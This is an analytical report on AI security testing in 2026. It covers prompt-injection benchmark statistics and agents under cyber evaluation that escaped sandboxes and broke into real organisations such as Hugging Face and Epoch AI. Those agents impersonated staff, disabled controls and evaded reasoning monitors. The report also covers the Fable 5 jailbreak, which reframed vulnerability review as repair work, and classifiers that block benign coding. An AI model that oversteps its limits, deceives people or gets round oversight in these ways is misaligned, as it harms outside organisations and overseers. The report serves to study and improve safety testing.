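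Anthropic's newer results need the same caution. The company reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, even if those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar ones. The result also covers only the attacks that Anthropic tried.

### What "within 15 attacks" counts

In December 2026, Gray Swan published prompt injection results for many current models in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. iAfrica reports that they ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) both describe the figure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. A model counts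 as compromised if any one of the 15 succeeds, so the figure is not the share of individual attacks that succeed.

If every attack had the same chance $p$ of working, and one result had no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-(1-P_k)^{1/k}$$

For Gemini 4 Argon, $p = 1 - 0.977^{1/15}$, or about 0.16%. For Nemotron, $p = 1 - 0.057^{1/15}$, or about 17%. The 15-attack rates differ by a factor of 41, and the implied single-attack rates by more than 100. The gap looks smaller at 15 attacks because no rate can exceed 100%.

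The formula can be checked where testers have published both rates. The table's figures for the three newer models are quoted in Schneier on Security. Its figures for Opus 4.5, which Gray Swan tested on an earlier benchmark, come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
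|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate is lower than the formula predicts every time, as it was for Nakash and colleagues' airline agent, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Suppose that attacks work 14% of the time in 22 scenarios out of 100, and never in the other 78. The average success rate would be 3.1% for one attempt and about 20% after 15, both of which match GPT-5.6 Sol's results. By then an attacker would have broken most of the 22 weak scenarios, so further attempts would hardly help, and the rate could never pass 22%. The formula, which assumes that attempts are independent, gives 96% after 100 attempts. The real distribution is surely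 less tidy, but the example shows why nobody should use the formula to predict what happens after many more attempts than the testers made.

Using the formula in reverse is also risky. GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated-attempt rate of 20.0% would imply a single-attempt rate of 1.5%, about half the measured 3.1%. Gemini 4 Argon's true single-attempt rate is therefore probably higher than 0.16%.

If an attacker learns from each failure, the tenth attempt may have a much better chance than the first, and the success rate can instead rise faster than the formula predicts. Gray Swan's benchmark probably measures little of this learning, because it runs attacks from past public competitions on each new release. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, claims successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the tracker's second-best score at 2.5%. A vendor has reasons to advertise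 such a finding, but one would expect it when somebody tries different attacks.

Gray Swan has its own commercial interests. It developed new benchmarks with Nvidia, and on 2 December it added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet". The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control. It also keeps the test items private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the scores harder for outsiders to check.

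### When a single-attempt score misleads

Whether a single-attempt score is useful depends on the attacker. If an attacker plants an injection on a popular page to catch anyone who visits, the average success rate is enough to estimate the harm. If 10,000 agents read the page and 0.2% obey, about 20 users lose something, however unevenly the failures are distributed. An attacker targeting one company can send its agent a different email every day, so the success rate over many attempts matters. GPT-5.6 Sol's single-attempt rate of 3.1% understates the risk from an attacker who tries 15 times.

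A single-attempt score can also rank models in the wrong order. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a Cisco study that compared single requests with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. Gemini 3 Pro's failure rate rose from about 18% on single requests to 73% in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single requests but had the lowest failure rate of all 15 models in conversations, about 8%. A buyer who relied on the single-request ranking would therefore have chosen the wrong model for resisting persistent attackers. Cisco's attackers typed their requests directly, so the percentages don't apply to hidden instructions.

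Not all developers publish the figures a buyer would need. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave one score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks.

### Human and automated testers

The best evidence for using human testers comes from *The Attacker Moves Second*, where human contestants together got past every defence they faced, including some that held up better against automated attacks. People can invent new kinds of deception, and they notice when an agent's reply hints at a weakness. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told TechCrunch that attackers once needed little more than an order to ignore previous instructions. According to iAfrica's account of the interview, they now write long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions.

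Contests are also a cheap way to find attacks. The 2025 competition paid about $2.77 in prizes per successful attack, although this excludes the organisers' costs and the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing. Many of the 62,000 successes were probably variations on one another, so the prize money per distinct attack was probably higher. Skilled attackers are scarce, however, and only 1,179 of the 4,508 red-teamers Gray Swan lists for its November 2026 contest broke a model at least once.

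Automated attackers can test every new version of an agent overnight, which no contest can do, so they are better suited to regression testing. OpenAI's attacker can also learn from reasoning that outsiders never see. The main weakness of automated attackers is that they keep repeating a trick that works unless their designers reward them for trying something new, whereas a person may get bored and look for another.

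The two methods therefore work best in sequence. People find new kinds of attack, then software produces variations and reruns them on each release. Gray Swan's tracker already does part of this by turning contest attacks into a benchmark. The benchmark will need new attacks regularly, because developers can raise their scores by learning to block the old ones.

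## Safety tests that reached real systems

Tests of hacking ability are riskier than attacks on a simulated shop, which lose nobody any money. The agent needs something to attack, and testers usually switch off its safeguards to see what it can do. Several times in 2026, agents under test broke into real organisations' systems, or tried to, because the boundaries testers relied on failed. The agents mostly used the same methods as human intruders, such as leaked passwords, software flaws and false identities.

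### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are computer environments closed off from other systems. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, a flaw in that service let them reach the internet from 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Agents in several runs had inferred that the site might hold solutions to their tasks.

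Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system and described detecting and analysing it largely with its own AI. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last hostile action came on 13 July, after the company's security team had cut network access.

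OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that on 20 July, 12 days after the agents got online, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

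The agents ran code on 41 of the processes that serve Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. Agents also gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In May, agents that lacked files for their training tasks began leaving notes for one another in the package service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked the package service offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew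 about and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

The independent research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the behaviour of the roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 (METR, 2026). OpenAI set the dates that the reviewers could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned repairs from the review. The reviewers therefore can't confirm OpenAI's account of how it handled the incident.

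### Anthropic and a block that did not exist

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records. These tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional organisation's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company had told its models they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the environments.

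Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs. It reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and Anthropic later added that it had deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used.
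- **An unreleased research model** broke into a third company's application, concluded that the company was real, and stopped.

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not identify any of them until 24 July, the day after it stopped all its cyber evaluations. It sent out notices on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth breach that this search had missed, made in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Breaches this rare are hard to find by spot checks. At a rate of six in 141,006, a reviewer reading 1,000 random transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one.

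Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. For a later assessment, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from points within the original transcript and altered the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. The missing network block let the agents reach real companies, but it doesn't explain why they carried on. The research model did stop, but that may have been luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

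Irregular also ran a test in May in which Google's Gemini broke into three companies, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026). The public learned of it only in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the Anthropic breaches as a supply-chain problem, and the Google case supports that view because developers that hire the same testing firm can all be exposed to its mistakes.

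### The AI Security Institute's open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what seven models could do, and had deliberately left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that the institute did not expect the agents to use this access against real people. The models' own restraint was therefore the only safeguard.

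In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are rough because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data on the morning of 28 July. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

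In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. Some of the agents' instructions had wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but this can't fully explain their behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed.

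### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

All of this was public by October. Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents running on Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to non-existent problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The model's built-in safeguards were on, and Trajectory apparently assumed they were enough for a test that was not about hacking.

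On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and test records. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages, some posing as Epoch employees, and made 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up. Trajectory found the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

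The two organisations moved the test to a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real site, finding new routes when the researchers blocked the first. From 26 October Epoch agreed to further tests with internet access, which generated more than 65,000 additional requests. The agents obtained credentials from a deliberately vulnerable copy, but TecnoAndroid describes only attempts to get them from the live site. Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Epoch has not independently confirmed that the agents were running on Gemini.

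### What testers changed

**Network isolation.** OpenAI now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet directly or through another service. It also puts two independent layers of network controls around them, so a single flaw should no longer be enough for a model to get out. AISI is adding finer controls to its cyber ranges, and its staff must now justify internet access each time. Anthropic has set requirements that outside firms must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to hacking.

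None of Anthropic's four prompts stated which systems the agent could attack, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Anthropic thinks clearly stated limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. AISI is adding checks that each task has a permitted solution. Written limits take little effort to write and probably help, but an agent can ignore them.

AISI is building monitors that can flag or block an action during a test. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning, and says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. But when Anthropic tried similar monitors on its own incidents, they missed Mythos 5's attack because the model's reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated. Separate monitors that can block actions in real time caught the behaviour reliably.

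**Authority to stop.** On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue because they saw no need to end it. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. It is also building a system that ends the test if nobody responds. OpenAI gives whoever is on call the authority to pause, and has promised to define who decides in a misalignment incident. Stopping a model also requires knowing where it is running. OpenAI recorded the research model's family as shut down by 23 July, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

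OpenAI and AISI both notified outside companies after the event. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and AISI told GitHub, the platform its agents had misused, before publishing. Trajectory had Epoch's consent only for the later tests, and admits that it should have had it before the first.

### Which tests and training runs stopped

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. ExploitGym was still blocked when OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and other cyber evaluations needed individual approval to restart.

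On 23 July, Anthropic halted all cyber evaluations. It also paused some AI training. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the training pause as temporary. Anthropic has since tested newer models on simulated versions of the incidents, so at least some of this work has resumed. AISI stopped all related evaluations and cut internal access to the most capable models.

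As of December 2026, it was unclear whether OpenAI had restarted ExploitGym or the research model, whether AISI had restored full access, or whether Trajectory had resumed testing.

### Realistic tests or isolated ones

The argument for realistic tests is that they can show developers risks they might otherwise overlook. Someone who steals a model, or has a universal jailbreak for it, can get past its safeguards, so a test with the safeguards on could understate the danger. Letting a model act in the real world can also reveal behaviour that simulations miss. AISI saw an agent deceive real people without being told to, a risk it says had been largely theoretical. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed that Mythos 5 would behave so badly.

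Simulated results are also hard to interpret. When Anthropic rebuilt the misconfigured exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The simulation can't show whether they correctly recognised a harmless exercise or are prone to the same convenient reasoning that Mythos 5 used on real systems.

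The argument for isolating tests is that outsiders otherwise bear a risk they never agreed to. Hugging Face had to clean up after an experiment it did not know about. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended. Isolated tests can still reveal a lot, including whether agents will try to break out. Trajectory put agents in an environment with no network, so no outsider was at risk. In all three completed runs, the agents disabled a fake control that appeared to block network access.

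Isolation can fail too, as it did at OpenAI. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment, and that researchers doubt better security alone will prevent similar incidents. This is a good reason to train models to behave well when isolation fails, as well as isolating them.

Testers can often avoid the worst of the trade-off by deciding separately whether to turn off safeguards and whether to allow internet access. They need to turn safeguards off to measure maximum hacking ability, but can usually supply the tools and web pages in advance without giving the system internet access. Testing how agents treat real organisations requires a live connection, but testers can keep the safeguards on and use organisations that have agreed to take part. This second kind of test would also better reflect how the released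 product behaves. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the instructions and software from its public coding product cut attacks on out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original rate.

Still, nobody has a safe way to test whether a model without safeguards would leave a real stranger's systems alone, because the test would put a stranger at risk.

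## Claude Fable 5: a reported bypass and its repair

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, but a few weeks before that test, Anthropic had withdrawn the model for almost three weeks because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic fixed the weakness by retraining a safety classifier. It disagreed with the US government about whether the weakness had been serious, and there was no accepted way to measure how serious a jailbreak is.

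### Release, suspension and return

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it, under a programme called Project Glasswing, only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model, so a serious failure of Fable 5's safeguards could give the public those abilities.

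Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that an outside bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours didn't find one either. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the government had approved the release.

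On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, has not explained why it went to the government.

A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control order barring foreign nationals from using them. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export under US rules, even inside the country, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its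 other models stayed available.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

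A business that ran its agents only on Fable 5 would have lost them that Friday evening. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*, argues that customers of American models learned from the episode to have fallback options, and that more US companies were considering models they could run themselves.

### The repair and the safety margin

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 code that contained security flaws, some already public and some planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary repair work. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws are. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

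Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the retrained classifier blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and a weaker model answers instead. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the repair was worth the extra false alarms. It also doesn't give a block rate for variations on the technique.

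Some of these false positives are deliberate. The classifier misjudges some requests close to the boundary, so Anthropic has it block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this buffer the safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, accepting that this would frustrate users.

In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of water supplies, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses include penetration testing, in which professionals break into systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic blocks these uses because it can't yet tell the professionals from criminals. Low-risk dual uses include finding weaknesses that other tools can already find, and the classifier blocks a large share of these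 requests. Benign uses include debugging and installing patches, and any block on these is likely to be a false positive.

Amazon's technique falls on the border between Anthropic's two safest categories, benign and low-risk. The benign category includes fixing simple or already identified flaws, and the low-risk category includes finding flaws that other models can also find. The repair therefore makes Fable 5 refuse work that Anthropic considers mostly defensive.

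The margin is adjustable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later change to the company's biology classifier, which now blocks far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one, but nothing clearly dangerous. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak, the kind FAR.AI searched for, unlocks a whole class of them.

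Anthropic said on 30 June that every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far was minor. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another jailbreak claim, which a hacker announced shortly after launch. Anthropic replied that it wasn't a real jailbreak.

A model with a wide margin refuses more harmless requests, which gives users more refusals to bypass and so leads to more minor jailbreaks. Anthropic found that other public models would identify the weaknesses described in Amazon's report without any bypass. If Fable 5 had been as permissive, Amazon would have had no jailbreak to report. Counting jailbreaks is therefore a poor way to compare models with different margins.

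The margin helps most when an attacker can shift the classifier's output only slightly. It helps much less against a jailbreak that completely hides the nature of a request, since the classifier then has nothing suspicious to detect. For those cases, Anthropic also trains the model itself to refuse and searches past conversations for patterns of misuse. To make those searches possible, it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, a policy it says has hurt it with customers.

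### Was the bypass serious?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the administration's case on X the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks also accused the company of inconsistency. He said it had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so he found it hard to see how a jailbreak "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" could be anything but serious (New Kerala, 2026).

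A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. An administration official said other models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level.

The government may have had another reason for the order. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. If the report is right, this concern was unrelated to Amazon's technique, and no change to Fable 5's classifier could have addressed it.

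Sacks's argument depends on the bypass giving users Mythos-level abilities. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government claimed it did. Anthropic tested this claim by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same weaknesses. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the demonstration of how to exploit one of those weaknesses.

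Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's paper at Anthropic's request and believed she was the only outside expert who had. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the behaviour as the finding, fixing and testing that defenders do every day. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

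Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. She was right about the effect on defenders, but Anthropic's figures suggest that the company could at least block the reported technique. Moussouris responded to the model's return with a post titled *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

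About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling for the controls to end (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). They argued that Mythos-class models are good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders were already using other models for the same work. Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is better evidence of what defenders need than of what Amazon found.

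Few of the technical claims have been independently checked. Moussouris reviewed the paper but doesn't report rerunning its tests. The comparison with weaker models and the 99% figure come from Anthropic. The company says researchers at CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but it gives none of their results.

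*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a clean result for the restored model. This is outside evidence, but FAR.AI did not design the test to look for narrow bypasses like Amazon's. The result does not rule out universal bypasses either. GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well in the test, yet Gleave mentions a universal bypass that got it to help with cyberattacks.

The available evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question, but the government has a better argument about who should decide. Anthropic complained that the order contained no details of the threat, but Moussouris's account implies that the company had Amazon's paper before the order arrived. Anthropic had judged for itself that the finding was minor. Officials had no agreed standard for checking that judgement or justifying their own.

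### Scoring a jailbreak

Security teams rate ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which helps them decide what to repair first. In July, Anthropic proposed a similar scale for jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Its drafting partners include Microsoft, Google and Amazon, the company that had reported the bypass. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

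Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results. One axis, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. Its top score, 4, is for output that matches a human expert or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs enough expertise to pick out the parts that work. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

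Breadth is the number of targets or tasks on which the technique works. Ease of weaponisation measures how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the maximum score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

Amazon's technique shows how much a rating depends on capability gain. The technique worked on several weaknesses, so it would score some points for breadth. It needed several manual steps, which would lower its score for ease of weaponisation, but the press has described it in detail, so it would now get full marks for discoverability. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, however, the capability gain is zero and the technique would be CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic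 thus proposed a scale on which the point it had argued in June can settle the rating. That doesn't make the scale wrong, but it is a good reason for someone other than the developer to score capability gain.

Reviewers may raise the final level above the calculated one but can't lower it. They might raise it if the developer can't quickly block the jailbreak, if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, or if a single output is severe enough.

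Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A jailbreak technique that could find only that flaw would score zero for breadth, but reviewers could still raise the level because a new critical flaw in such common software is an emergency by itself.

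If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds Log4Shell, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is zero. The model does the same thing in both cases, but the rating falls because the tools available to everyone else have improved.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

OpenAI was not among Anthropic's first partners. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include both companies as well as Microsoft and Google DeepMind, later released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari says in *Explained* that the framework aims to give developers a common way to measure how serious a bypass of their cybersecurity safeguards is. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the ratings in the meantime.

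According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum also uses four scores, each from 0 to 3. It groups them into severity and likelihood, then combines the two into a rating from low to critical. The two drafts are very similar, but they describe the ends of their scales differently:

| What the score measures | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
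| Gain over existing tools | 0 ends the scoring; 4 means expert-level help with severe consequences | 0 means no improvement; 3 means abilities similar to those of the model without safeguards |
| Range of uses | 0 if it works on only one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work | 0 if an expert must steer it; 3 if a novice can automate an attack with little effort |
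| Ease of finding the technique | 0 for months of specialist work or a confidential report; full marks if public | 0 if it needs great expense, special access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |

The Forum's top score for capability gain can be hard to apply. A jailbreak might remove every safeguard from a model that is poor at hacking. The attacker would have access to everything the model can do, which fits the description of a 3, but might gain nothing over existing tools, which fits the description of a 0. The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so reviewers will need a clear rule for such cases.

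### When severity falls without a repair

Both drafts rate a jailbreak by comparing it with the other tools available to attackers at the time. A developer could therefore leave a jailbreak unrepaired, and its rating would still fall as those tools improved.

A universal jailbreak that let Fable 5 join several weaknesses into a complete attack without human help would rate very highly in 2026, because Kahn considers this the ability that makes Mythos special. He expected some open-weight model to gain the same ability within months. After that happened, the capability gain from jailbreaking Fable 5 would drop to zero, even though the jailbreak would still work and attackers in general would be better equipped than before.

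The lower rating makes sense for deciding what to repair first, because blocking the jailbreak would do little to stop attackers, who could use the open-weight model instead, and a stricter classifier might hinder honest programmers. But the rating would be badly misleading as a measure of whether Fable 5's safeguards work.

The comparison also lets one developer's weak safeguards improve another's rating. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic. The attacker gains little, because criminal services and language models with fewer safeguards already offer this. Two developers could each leave a jailbreak unrepaired because the other's model offers the same help. To be more useful, ratings could also record what would happen if every developer repaired the same weakness.

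An older scale, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, makes no comparison with other tools. Its score out of 10 depends on the share of vendors affected (*V*), the share of models affected (*M*), the share of subjects to which users can adapt the technique (*R*), and the quality of the output (*F*):

$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models scores 6.95. If it affected all of them and nothing else changed, the score would rise to 8.4. On Anthropic's scale, the score would fall if every rival model turned out to give the same help. 0DIN's approach is better for measuring how widespread a weakness is, and Anthropic's is better for estimating what one developer could prevent by acting alone.

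A changing baseline can also make an old jailbreak more serious. If Anthropic's next model can find flaws that no other tool can, a rewording trick that scores zero on Fable 5 could score highly on its successor. Developers' regression tests should therefore include jailbreaks that scored zero.

Neither draft fully answers the objection. Anthropic's rule against lowering the level below the calculated score doesn't help, because the calculated score itself falls. The Forum stresses that a score of zero doesn't mean a jailbreak is harmless, and leaves such cases to a developer's ordinary policies and security ratings. CVSS is a more useful precedent because it scores a flaw's lasting features separately from those that change over time. A jailbreak rating could do the same by giving its date, the tools used for comparison and whether the jailbreak still works.

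### Getting outsiders to report jailbreaks

Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and promises to start work on temporary defences as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. The two posts announcing the programme don't mention payment.

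Bug bounties are harder to run for jailbreaks than for ordinary software because it is less clear what counts as a valid finding. A researcher who gets a harmless answer out of the safety margin has bypassed the classifier but found little that would help an attacker. Paying for every such answer would attract many minor reports, but paying only for universal jailbreaks would give researchers no reason to report a technique like Amazon's.

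Paying by severity would solve part of this problem, but Anthropic's scale would need changing first. A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the maximum if it is public. A researcher who reported privately could therefore earn less than one who posted the same technique online before claiming the reward.

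## Claude Fable 5: sending blocked requests to a weaker model

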